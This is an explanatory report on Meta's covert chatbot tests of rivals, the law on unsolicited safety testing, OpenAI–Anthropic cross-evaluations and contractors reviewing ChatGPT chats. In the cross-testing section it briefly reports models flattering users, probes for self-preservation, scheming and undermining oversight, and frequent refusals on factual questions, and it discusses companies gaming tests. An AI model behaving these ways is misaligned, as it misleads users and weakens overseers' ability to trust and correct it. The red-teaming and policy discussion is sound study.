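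Meta's statement omits the best argument for secrecy, which is that an unannounced test shows what an ordinary user would get, while a company that knows a test is coming can prepare for it. It could fix the chatbot's answers to the questions it expects, tighten its filters for a week or give the testers' accounts special treatment. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over.

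That is a good reason not to warn a company before or during a test, but it does not explain why Meta said nothing afterwards. Once the August 2025 round was over, Meta could have sent each company its own chatbot's failures, which would have spoiled only a repeat of the same prompts. If the workers had found a chatbot encouraging a suicidal child, OpenAI, Google or Character.AI could then have fixed the problem for real children. The workers may have found nothing so serious, but if they did find something like that, Meta kept it from the only people who could fix it.

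### What the companies' terms forbid

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the company's terms of service, which may include a separate usage policy. The relevant rules cover testing without permission, using a false identity and reusing the chatbot's answers.

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. A copy printed on 3 October 2025 already included the ban on unsolicited testing, so the ban applied to the last months of Cannes. It may not have been in force during the August 2025 round. Google forbids attempts to bypass Gemini's safety filters, and Character.AI forbids harmful and illegal content and evading technical measures.

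OpenAI does not define unsolicited safety testing. The same policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as nobody uses the results to train a competing model. A person who asks ChatGPT 50 questions about dieting and compares the answers with Gemini's could be doing either safety testing or benchmarking. This vagueness gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over which testers to tolerate. OpenAI may also grant exceptions to partners case by case.

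The fake profiles look like the clearest breach. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require "accurate and complete information" at registration and forbid users from sharing their login details. Covalen's list of invented birth dates is hard to reconcile with the registration rule. Its list of passwords also points to a breach of the rule against sharing logins, if workers used one another's accounts. Character.AI prohibits misrepresented personas, according to Ticong, and Google restricts misleading activity.

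Character.AI said that the project violated its terms. Google had not approved the tests, but it could not tell from the available information whether they broke its rules, The Decoder reports. OpenAI said only that it was looking into the matter. The Next Web writes that all three companies bar this kind of testing, which is a stronger claim than Google made.

OpenAI's European terms and its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply elsewhere, both forbid customers to use its chatbot's answers "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and "develop" covers more than "train". The November 2026 policy explicitly forbids using the answers to write scoring rules for training a substitute model, to choose its training data or to rank its outputs. It also covers work done for another party or through someone else, and answers first collected for an evaluation. If Meta repeated Cannes today and used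 ChatGPT's replies to write the scoring rules for its own model's training, it would break this policy even if no reply entered the training data. OpenAI announced the change on 21 October, less than four months after WIRED's report, but described it as a general clarification.

These rules also affect people who don't sell chatbots. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers faces the same ban as Meta, but has far less money for lawyers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of chatbot companies' conditions of use, describes a wider decline in researchers' access to technology companies' data and tools. Companies have reduced special access for researchers, started charging for it or withdrawn it. Some platforms no longer let researchers share data for peer review.

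### Contract and computer-access law

Breaking terms of service is usually a matter for contract law. The main US criminal law in this area is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. For years prosecutors and companies argued that a person could exceed their access just by using a computer for a forbidden purpose.

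The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that this did not break the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for an improper reason. Under the ruling, people exceed authorised access when they enter files or other areas of a computer that are off limits to them. The majority noted that the government's broader reading could make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

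By that standard, the Cannes workers probably committed no crime under the Act. They typed into a box open to every user and received the chatbot's replies. They lied about their age, but an adult who claims to be 13 is asking for a more restricted service, not trying to get past a barrier. The question is not fully settled, because the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether limits on access have to be technical or can also come from a contract or policy.

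*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that collecting data can break a user agreement even if it does not violate the Act. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles to sell analysis to employers. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that collecting pages open to everybody probably did not count as access without authorisation. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. The parties then settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. For the purposes of the settlement, hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability under the Act for the use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. That concession binds nobody else, but it points to a legal risk for companies whose contractors keep many false profiles.

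Meta was the company objecting to unauthorized access in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The same appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. But it found that Power Ventures, which let users manage several social networks at once, did violate the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI could not have sent Meta such a letter about Cannes, because they did not know it was happening. Now that they know, they can, and any repeat would be much riskier.

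In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges merely because somebody broke an access restriction in terms of service, and it gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites as an example. A later administration can change this policy, and it does not stop a company from suing.

A contract claim would be easier to make but might not achieve much. OpenAI can suspend or close an account that breaks its rules, but this would hardly deter a contractor with spare accounts, though it is a serious threat to a researcher who depends on one. To win substantial damages, OpenAI would have to show a loss, and answering several thousand prompts costs it little. A court order to stop the testing and delete the data would be more useful. OpenAI's worldwide terms require private arbitration for most disputes but allow it to seek a court order against unauthorised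 use.

### Work done from Ireland

Covalen is based in Dublin, according to 爱范儿, so at least some of the work probably took place in Ireland. Residents of Ireland contract with OpenAI Ireland Ltd, which is also in Dublin.

Even so, Irish contract law might not apply. OpenAI's European terms apply the law of the user's home country to consumers, but commercial users accept California law and San Francisco courts. Cannes was plainly a commercial user, so a California court could hear a dispute between two Dublin companies over prompts typed in Dublin.

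It is less clear who broke the contract. Anyone who opens an account for another organisation must have the authority to accept the terms on its behalf. If Covalen instructed its workers to open the accounts, OpenAI could argue that Covalen was bound, and perhaps Meta too. But the person who clicked "accept" was a contract worker using an invented name. Suing that worker would be pointless and cruel, and OpenAI seems very unlikely to do it. Still, a contractor that asks workers to do this should promise in writing to cover any legal claim against them.

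Irish criminal law would apply to acts committed in Ireland, regardless of the contract. The Criminal Justice (Offences Relating to Information Systems) Act 2017 makes it an offence to access a computer system intentionally, without lawful authority or reasonable excuse, by "infringing a security measure". The EU directive that the act implements states in a recital that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecution, so opening an account with a false age is unlikely to be enough for a prosecution. A prosecutor might argue that a prompt designed to defeat a safety filter infringes a security measure, but such a filter mainly controls what the chatbot will write, and defeating it does not give the user access to a closed part of the system. American law could also apply, since a prompt typed in Dublin may reach a computer in the United States.

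### Tests that rivals agree to

Competitors can test each other openly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models in June and July, and both published their findings on 27 August. Covalen's workers finished their 45,000 prompts that same month.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company tested through the other's interface for software developers and relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models that would have interrupted the tests. Neither shared its models' weights. Anthropic mainly tested whether the models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to defeat its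 safeguards, invented facts or schemed.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users do harm. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree too readily. OpenAI found that Claude handled conflicting instructions well but did worse than o3 and o4-mini when testers tried to defeat the models' safeguards. On difficult factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

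Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result in which a competitor's model did better than its own. The exercise also gave each company a chance to fix problems the other had found. Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as an exact ranking, because each knew its own models far better than the other's.

These tests could not have replaced Cannes, because they examined models through a technical interface with some protections relaxed, whereas a teenager uses a finished app with age settings and every filter switched on. An agreement could cover the app as well. The company would supply accounts that it treats as belonging to minors and promise not to monitor or adjust them. The tester would choose the date and keep the prompts secret until testing ended. The company could still cheat, but it would be breaking a written promise, and a few undisclosed accounts would help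 the tester catch it. The main weakness is that a company with a bad product can refuse to take part.

### Independent tests with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tests chatbots without waiting for their developers to invite it. For its report *Meta AI*, testers used accounts that listed teenage ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and Meta's separate AI app. They raised many of the topics that appear in the Cannes spreadsheets, so their tests were roughly like those Meta ran on its rivals' chatbots.

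The testers found that Meta's chatbot often failed to respond properly when a supposed teenager disclosed self-harm, and that it sometimes helped with dangerous plans. It also blocked some legitimate requests for support, and some of its companion characters claimed to be real people. Common Sense Media rated the risk to teenagers as unacceptable and told Meta to block under-18s until it had rebuilt its safety systems. Common Sense Media has also published an assessment of Character.AI, one of the three services in Cannes.

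One finding shows why a tester might need to keep a false account for some time. The chatbot saved notes about each user to personalise later conversations. When one tester posed as a girl with an eating disorder, it saved details of the girl's weight and hunger but left out that she loved her sister and liked history. It then brought up the harmful details in later chats, which a tester who sent only a single prompt would not have seen.

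Common Sense Media's report describes failures as regular or occasional and quotes striking examples, but it gives no rate that a reader could compare with another chatbot's. Cannes, with tens of thousands of logged prompts, may well have produced better evidence on that point, so it is a pity that Meta kept the results to itself. Common Sense Media also has ties to the industry, having announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024. That does not make its criticism of Meta wrong, but readers should know about it.

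The false ages probably broke Meta's rules, since Facebook requires users to give accurate personal information. Few people would condemn the test for that alone, because the testers warned parents about a product that their children could already use. But a standard that condemned Cannes merely for breaking terms of service would condemn this test too. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook, saying they had breached its terms.

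### Safe harbours for testers

A safe harbour would protect honest testers without requiring them to ask permission each time. Shayne Longpre and colleagues set out a detailed proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

The proposal would give legal and technical protection to people who test developers' systems in good faith and follow established rules for reporting flaws. Developers would promise not to sue them and also not to suspend their accounts, since a legal promise is of little use to a researcher who loses access halfway through a study. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or another trusted body could check applicants in advance, or the developer could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Developers would then have less power to admit friendly researchers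 and shut out critical ones.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of conduct for testers, and reporting programmes at each developer that cover safety problems as well as conventional security holes. It also calls for a central body to pass reports to every developer affected, because a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others.

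Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's promise of safe harbour on Bugcrowd and its rewards for reporting safety flaws protect some testers who follow its guidelines. But its usage policy of November 2026 still bans unsolicited safety testing in general, with exceptions for chosen partners, so the company still chooses its critics. An attempt to get help from US copyright law failed in October 2024, when the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, declined to exempt this kind of AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as companies' terms of service.

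Cannes would not have qualified under either proposal, because Meta did not follow any company's reporting rules or pass on its findings. A competitor that did both could qualify in principle, but a developer would have good reason to also demand a promise that its rival would not use the answers to build a product.

### When unannounced testing is acceptable

Almost any tester can claim to act in the public interest, so the claim alone does little to justify testing without permission. Meta and Common Sense Media, for example, both appeal to child safety, which is plainly a matter of public interest. It is more useful to consider what the tester does with the results.

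Publishing the results matters most. It lets parents avoid a dangerous product, lets other researchers check the work, and gives the tested company a chance to respond. It is also a reasonable test of motive, since a developer that wants only a commercial advantage has good reason to keep the results private. A tester can publish failure rates by topic and an outline of the method without releasing every prompt. Meta could do this now with the August 2025 data, and should include its own chatbot's results on the same prompts.

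A tester who finds a serious failure, such as a chatbot telling a child how to hurt themselves, should inform the company within days rather than wait for publication, even if that spoils the rest of the test. Testers keep a test secret to get an accurate measurement, but accuracy does not justify leaving a known danger in place for months.

Independence helps, but seems less important than either of these. A competitor may choose questions on which its own product does well, or publish only when it wins. It may also be the only organisation that can afford 45,000 prompts. Once readers know about a test, they can allow for bias if the tester names its interest and publishes its method.

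A developer that still wants to hide its identity could register the plan with a government institute such as UK AISI before testing begins. The institute would know who was testing, why, and when the results were due, and the tested company would learn all of this at the end. This would also be much better for the contract workers, who could be told truthfully that someone outside the developer had looked at what they were being asked to do.

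## Users' conversations as material for contractors

The Cannes workers had to invent troubled teenagers, but a developer can read its users' real conversations to see how its chatbot answers people in trouble. These conversations contain things that nobody would think to put in a test, such as the way people ramble, change the subject or leave out the one fact that matters.

### How a chat reaches a reviewer

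In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contract workers to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers, in what the company calls Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real users' prompts. OpenAI confirmed some of the account, including that sensitive details can get through to the reviewers.

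Suppose a nurse asks ChatGPT how to tell her manager that she has depression. Whether OpenAI may use the conversation to improve its models depends first on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal accounts. Turning it off protects new conversations, but if the nurse later clicks the thumbs-down button under an answer, OpenAI may still use that conversation.

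If OpenAI selects the nurse's conversation for review, it first runs the text through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that looks for personal information and removes it. The text then becomes a task on a dashboard, where a contract worker can pick it up. The worker may see one prompt or the whole conversation. The dashboard does not show her username.

However, it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt. This describes what the person has used ChatGPT for, and it can include where they may live and other facts about them. The nurse might have left her town out of this conversation but mentioned it in another one months ago.

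The reviewer reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers look for condescension, flattery, emojis and "AI-speak". They also mark an answer down if the chatbot pretends to be human, for example by starting a sentence with "as a chef". The guide Cox saw lists accuracy among the qualities of an excellent response, but Tech Times UK reports that reviewers flag only obvious mistakes.

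The guide tells reviewers to escalate any task that contains personal information or raises "potential safety concerns". This rule is sensible, but it takes effect only after a reviewer has read the material, such as a phone number that the filter missed.

Project Lily rates the quality of answers. It is separate from OpenAI's safety review, in which the company examines chats when it detects that a user is planning to hurt other people. The two have very different justifications. Many people would accept a human reading a threat to kill somebody, but not a human reading about their divorce to reduce the chatbot's use of emojis.

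The line between quality and safety is less clear in what the reviewers rate. A chatbot's flattery can be a serious danger to vulnerable people, and Cox notes that several lawsuits blame GPT-4o, an overly flattering ChatGPT model, for users' suicides. A reviewer who marks down a fawning answer to a desperate person is doing a kind of safety work. This supports OpenAI's case for having humans read some conversations, but it doesn't explain why they need to read so many kinds.

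### The memory summary

The memory summary seems the hardest part of the project to defend, because removing a username protects people much less if the reviewer then gets a short biography. The programmer Simon Willison had to restart an experiment with ChatGPT after realising that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats included his location, the small town of Half Moon Bay in California.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zafar, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking it to remember anything. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. The sample is small, and stored memories may differ from the summaries that OpenAI shows to reviewers. Still, the study suggests that a summary built from such entries will often reveal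 something private that the user never chose to save.

OpenAI has a reason to include the summary. If ChatGPT used the nurse's history to personalise its answer, a reviewer has to see that history to tell whether the answer suits her. But a reviewer does not need to know her town to judge whether a reply is condescending. OpenAI could show the summary only for tasks that test personalisation, and remove places, employers and illnesses unless the answer depended on them.

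### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other developers also have people read chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review for users who switch the relevant setting on, and removes account identifiers before the review. Whether this is a clear choice by the user depends on how the company asks. When Anthropic introduced the choice to existing users in 2025, it used a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch already set to "on", so a user who clicked the button without reading the rest had agreed.

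Google is more direct. It tells users in the Gemini app that humans review some saved chats. In its privacy notice, Google has also warned users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and has said it may keep reviewed chats for up to three years even if users delete the originals. Google discloses this retention rule even though many users would dislike it.

The most worrying reports concern Meta. In 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. They had found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, platforms that recruit people to help train AI. According to Smith's (2025) summary, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, the workers saw users give their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner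 and sent it selfies and explicit photos. The workers thought unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other Silicon Valley clients.

Four people cannot establish how often this happens across a company of Meta's size, but their comparison deserves some weight because workers on these platforms often move between clients. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle any they come across. It added that its published policies allow contractors on personalisation projects to see certain personal information, so on some projects this exposure is intended.

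This practice predates chatbots. Smith recalls that in 2019 newspapers found contractors listening to recordings from Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Xbox, and that Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats. Apple suspended the work, then resumed it only for users who opted in, and said that its own employees would do the listening. So a very large company has already used an opt-in setting instead of a default-on one, and it kept offering Siri.

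### What a privacy filter misses

OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as a small model that can process large amounts of text quickly and take context into account. The company has released the model's weights, so anyone can test it. According to its model card, Privacy Filter is a token-classification model, which means it divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and labels each one. It uses the words on both sides of a token to label it, which helps it distinguish "Jordan" the person from "Jordan" the country.

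The labels cover names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, identifying web links, private dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. A filter like this can fail in two different ways.

OpenAI warns that the filter may miss items it is supposed to catch, such as uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and that it makes more mistakes when it has little context, especially in short passages. People often write short messages to chatbots, and they misspell names, mix languages and use nicknames.

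A filter can remove everything on its list and still leave a person easy to identify. The sentence "I'm the only midwife on the island and the mayor's wife is about to give birth" contains no name, number or address, but anyone who knows the island could identify both women. Details that seem harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. An employer, a rare illness and the date of a car accident may be enough for a colleague or a local journalist to identify them. A filter that removed all such details would leave very little for the reviewer to judge.

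OpenAI's filter did well in the company's published tests. Ben, writing on the blog of the software vendor Grepture, reports that it had a recall of 98.04% on a public benchmark called PII-Masking-300k, meaning it found about 98 of every 100 items it should have found. Its precision was 94.04%, so about six of every 100 items it removed were harmless. The benchmark consists largely of artificial text, and the filter can do much worse on messy material such as medical notes and web pages. OpenAI told 404 Media only that it uses "a version of" the filter, so the one that protects ChatGPT users may perform better or worse than the public one.

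Even a good filter lets many details through when the number of conversations is large. Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Suppose that OpenAI sends 1,000,000 conversations to reviewers and that 5% of them contain one identifying detail:

- 1,000,000 × 5% = 50,000 conversations with an identifying detail
- 50,000 × 95% = 47,500 in which the filter catches it
- 50,000 − 47,500 = 2,500 that reach a person with the detail intact

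If the filter's recall were 98.04%, as on the benchmark, instead of 95%, 980 conversations would get through. If it caught only 40% of the details, as it might on difficult text, 30,000 would get through.

The example also understates how many conversations would get past the filter with details exposed, because it assumes one detail per conversation. Recall measures the share of individual details caught, but a reader needs only one that was missed. Suppose that each of the 50,000 conversations contains five details, and that the filter has a 98.04% chance of catching each one independently. It would catch all five in only about 91% of conversations (0.9804⁵), so about 4,700 would reach a reviewer with at least one detail visible. A filter is therefore least likely to completely clean the long, confiding conversations that would embarrass people most.

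### What European law asks of the developer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. OpenAI stores the nurse's conversation under her account, so the conversation is personal data while OpenAI holds it. The regulation distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor, which handles them on the controller's behalf. For ChatGPT users in the EU, the controller is OpenAI's Irish company. A contractor that rates answers according to OpenAI's rulebook is a processor. If the contractor used the same conversations for its own purpose, such as training its own model, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal justification.

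The controller needs a lawful basis for each use, and consent is only one of six. OpenAI relies on another, "legitimate interests", for improving its models. This basis requires a company to have a genuine interest, to need the data to pursue it, and to show that the user's rights do not outweigh it. Regulators also consider whether users could reasonably expect the use and whether they can easily object. Improving a chatbot is a genuine interest, and using real conversations is probably necessary to some extent. It is harder to show that users expect this use. Cox found prompts in which people asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, which suggests they did not expect other people to read it.

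When the controller collects data from people, it must also tell them who will receive it, or at least which categories of recipient will. Processors count as recipients. The regulation requires this notice to be concise and easy to understand, so a vague mention of partners deep in a long policy may not be enough. Users can also ask for more detail later. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who asks is entitled to know the recipients' actual identities, with narrow exceptions. A ChatGPT user in Vienna could therefore ask OpenAI which outsourcing firms had received their conversations, and OpenAI would have to name them unless an exception applied.

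Sensitive data cause the most trouble. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other matters unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but a company's legitimate interests are not. People constantly discuss these subjects with chatbots. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case against Meta that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban. OpenAI could reply that it does not look for sensitive data and tries to filter out identifying details. That may persuade a regulator if the sensitive item is a stray remark, but it is much less convincing for a conversation about depression that OpenAI has chosen to show a reviewer.

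OpenAI must have a written contract with a contractor before sharing personal data with it. The contractor must follow documented instructions, bind its workers to confidentiality, keep the data secure, get permission before using subcontractors, submit to audits, report breaches to OpenAI promptly, and delete or return the data when the job ends. These duties answer some of the questions that contracts with external evaluators often leave open, particularly about deletion. But they apply only to personal data, so they do not protect an evaluator's private test questions.

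Finally, the data may leave Europe. If a reviewer in Texas or Nairobi opens a European user's conversation, that can count as a transfer abroad even if the file stays on a server in Dublin. The controller must then rely on an adequacy decision, which is an official finding that the other country protects data adequately, or on another safeguard, usually standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework. These requirements create a lot of paperwork for a firm that recruits freelancers in dozens of countries.

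Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to Constantin, €9 million was for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and the authority also ordered six months of public information advertising on television and radio. The case concerned OpenAI's use of personal data to train ChatGPT in its early days, not Project Lily. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so it is safer to treat the decision as one regulator's opinion than as settled law.

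### *EDPS v SRB*: data that are personal for one holder and not another

OpenAI might argue that these duties matter less once it removes the username, because the contractor cannot tell who wrote the prompt. The Court of Justice considered a very similar argument on 4 September 2025.

The case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes that only it could match to the people, and sent more than a thousand of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions.

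The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) sided with the complainants. A lower court overturned that decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice then set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

Both sides can cite the judgment. The Court held that pseudonymised data, which have had direct identifiers removed but can still be linked back to a person by someone who has kept the means to do so, are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no realistic means of identifying who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data for Deloitte, although they remained personal data for the agency. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking.

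The agency lost on the duty to inform. The Court held that this duty arises when the controller collects the data, and that whether the data are personal must be judged from the controller's point of view. People needed to know about Deloitte before deciding whether to comment, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify them. The Court applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the relevant rules closely match the GDPR's.

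The ruling makes it very hard for OpenAI to argue that it had no duty to mention the contractors on Project Lily because they see no usernames. As Constantin points out, it does not matter whether a contractor in North America could work out who wrote a prompt. But the ruling does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. One of the company's policies allows authorised staff and trusted service providers to access users' content, including to improve its models, and a controller may name categories of recipient instead of individual firms. A court would have to decide whether users could understand from this wording that people would read their chats.

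Under the other half of the ruling, a contractor that cannot identify anyone in the data may have few duties of its own under the GDPR. Reviewers at Deloitte, however, saw comments about a bank's valuation, while reviewers on Project Lily see intimate conversations in which the filter has missed some names, sometimes accompanied by a summary of the user's life. A contractor would be unwise to assume that nobody in a batch of such material is identifiable.

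In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this holder-by-holder test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The same proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and people would have a right to object. Such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. The new definition would mainly benefit recipients who cannot identify anyone. It would do little for OpenAI, which can look up the account.

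### What American law asks

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so a company's legal position depends heavily on what it told its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including leaving out important information in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The closest precedent is its 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using recordings to train software without proper consent. Ring's terms gave it a right to use recordings to improve its products, but the FTC said Ring had buried this information. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain material derived from the videos.

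The comparison with Ring is uncomfortable for OpenAI, although the cases differ. The FTC also accused Ring of giving its staff far wider access than they needed, which some abused, whereas OpenAI filters its data and limits what reviewers see. Because Ring settled, no court ruled on whether a broad clause about product improvement would have been enough.

California's privacy law lets a business pass personal information to a service provider without offering customers the opt-out that applies to sales, provided that the contract between them includes certain terms. The contract must list the purposes for which the contractor may use the data and forbid it to sell them, use them for anything else or, in most cases, combine them with data from other clients. The contractor must tell the business if it can no longer comply, and the business must be able to stop misuse. A European processor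 contract does roughly the same. These terms protect users against contractors that misuse their data, but they don't give users any say in whether a contractor reads their chats.

Soon after the 404 Media report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes their central allegation, that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were while people at outside companies reviewed millions of chats without users' consent. The figure of millions comes from the plaintiffs, and Cox's report gives no total. Unless a judge certifies a class, the case covers only the two people who brought it. OpenAI may invoke the arbitration clause in its terms to keep the case out of court.

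OpenAI might defend itself by arguing that users consented. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026, in a different privacy case, the company asked a court to dismiss a user's claim, arguing that she had consented to the alleged disclosures of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy. American courts accept this defence fairly often, but not automatically. In a 2024 case about Google's Chrome browser, a federal appeals court held that a judge must ask whether a reasonable user who read Google's disclosures would have understood that they were agreeing to the practice.

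Some plaintiffs have sued under wiretapping laws, which in California can require everyone in a conversation to consent before a third party listens in. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a run of such cases against voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. A wiretapping claim fits Project Lily poorly. The nurse was writing to OpenAI, so OpenAI did not eavesdrop on her, and the reviewers later read a stored copy, whereas a wiretap typically captures a message in transit.

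### Does a default setting amount to consent?

Under the GDPR, a default-on setting is not consent, because the regulation requires a clear affirmative act. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count. In the United States, whether such a setting counts as consent depends on the state, the claim and the wording, and OpenAI may well win some cases because its users accepted a policy.

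Consent in the ordinary sense requires people to know what they are agreeing to. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users don't know humans are reading them. 404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users about this. OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Users have no reason to look for that page unless they already suspect that people read their chats. The name "Improve the model for everyone" doesn't alert them to this, and they could easily take it to mean that a computer learns from their chats.

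The companies' best answer is that they do not need consent in this sense, and that requiring it would make chatbots worse. European law allows other justifications for using personal data, and people benefit every day from services that learn from their customers without asking each one. Relying only on volunteers would also skew the sample. People who opt in are probably more enthusiastic about technology and less likely to be in distress, so the company would learn less about the users whom a flattering or careless answer could hurt most. Each user also loses little, because a reviewer who sees hundreds of nameless prompts has no interest in any one of them.

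The risk of skewed samples is a good argument for reading some conversations without asking first, but not for keeping quiet about it. Google's notice in Gemini shows that a company can tell users plainly and still run a popular chatbot. If OpenAI believes that most people would not mind, it can test this by putting the same notice above the text box. It has strong evidence that many users had not agreed if it fears they would then switch the setting off.

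Volunteers can also supply more data than the argument implies. For the WildChat research project, academics offered free access to ChatGPT to people who expressly agreed to have their chats collected and published, and gathered a million conversations. The sample was skewed, but a developer could correct for some of this by paying people of different ages and backgrounds to take part. It could also keep a smaller default-on sample to find problems that volunteers' chats do not reveal. That sample should leave out the memory summary and any conversation in which the user asks the chatbot to keep a secret.

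Children complicate every version of the companies' answer. In October 2026 another proposed class action accused OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and using it to train its models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. The claim is unproven. But a 13-year-old is much less likely than an adult to find a help page or understand what the setting does, and in many places the law requires a parent's agreement for younger children. Developers increasingly try to estimate which users are minors so they can apply stricter rules to them. They could use the same estimate to keep those users' conversations away from reviewers unless a parent has agreed.

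## What contract workers are told, shown and asked to provide

Contract workers who read chats and write test prompts often know very little about the job they have accepted. In medicine, informed consent means that people understand what will happen to them and what could go wrong, and that they are free to refuse. For these workers, it would mean knowing who the client is, what the project is for, what kind of material it involves, how that material might affect their health, and what will happen to any recordings or documents they hand over.

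### Unnamed clients and sudden endings

Mercor recruits professionals to write and grade training data for AI developers. About 30,000 people work through it each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in this industry for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

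One contract worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. Mercor's offer required her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She signed immediately. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Work stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the project was over. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the induction call, which is very little time to consider a job's risks, especially for someone who needs rent money.

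Katya's new job was to rate a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She could not guess which company had collected their chats.

Workers who discover the client's name are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, they can say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some are so afraid of breaking this rule that they make up their own names to replace project codenames. For example, they refer to "Raven" as "Poe" on public forums. METR's staff also use codenames, but they know which model they are testing.

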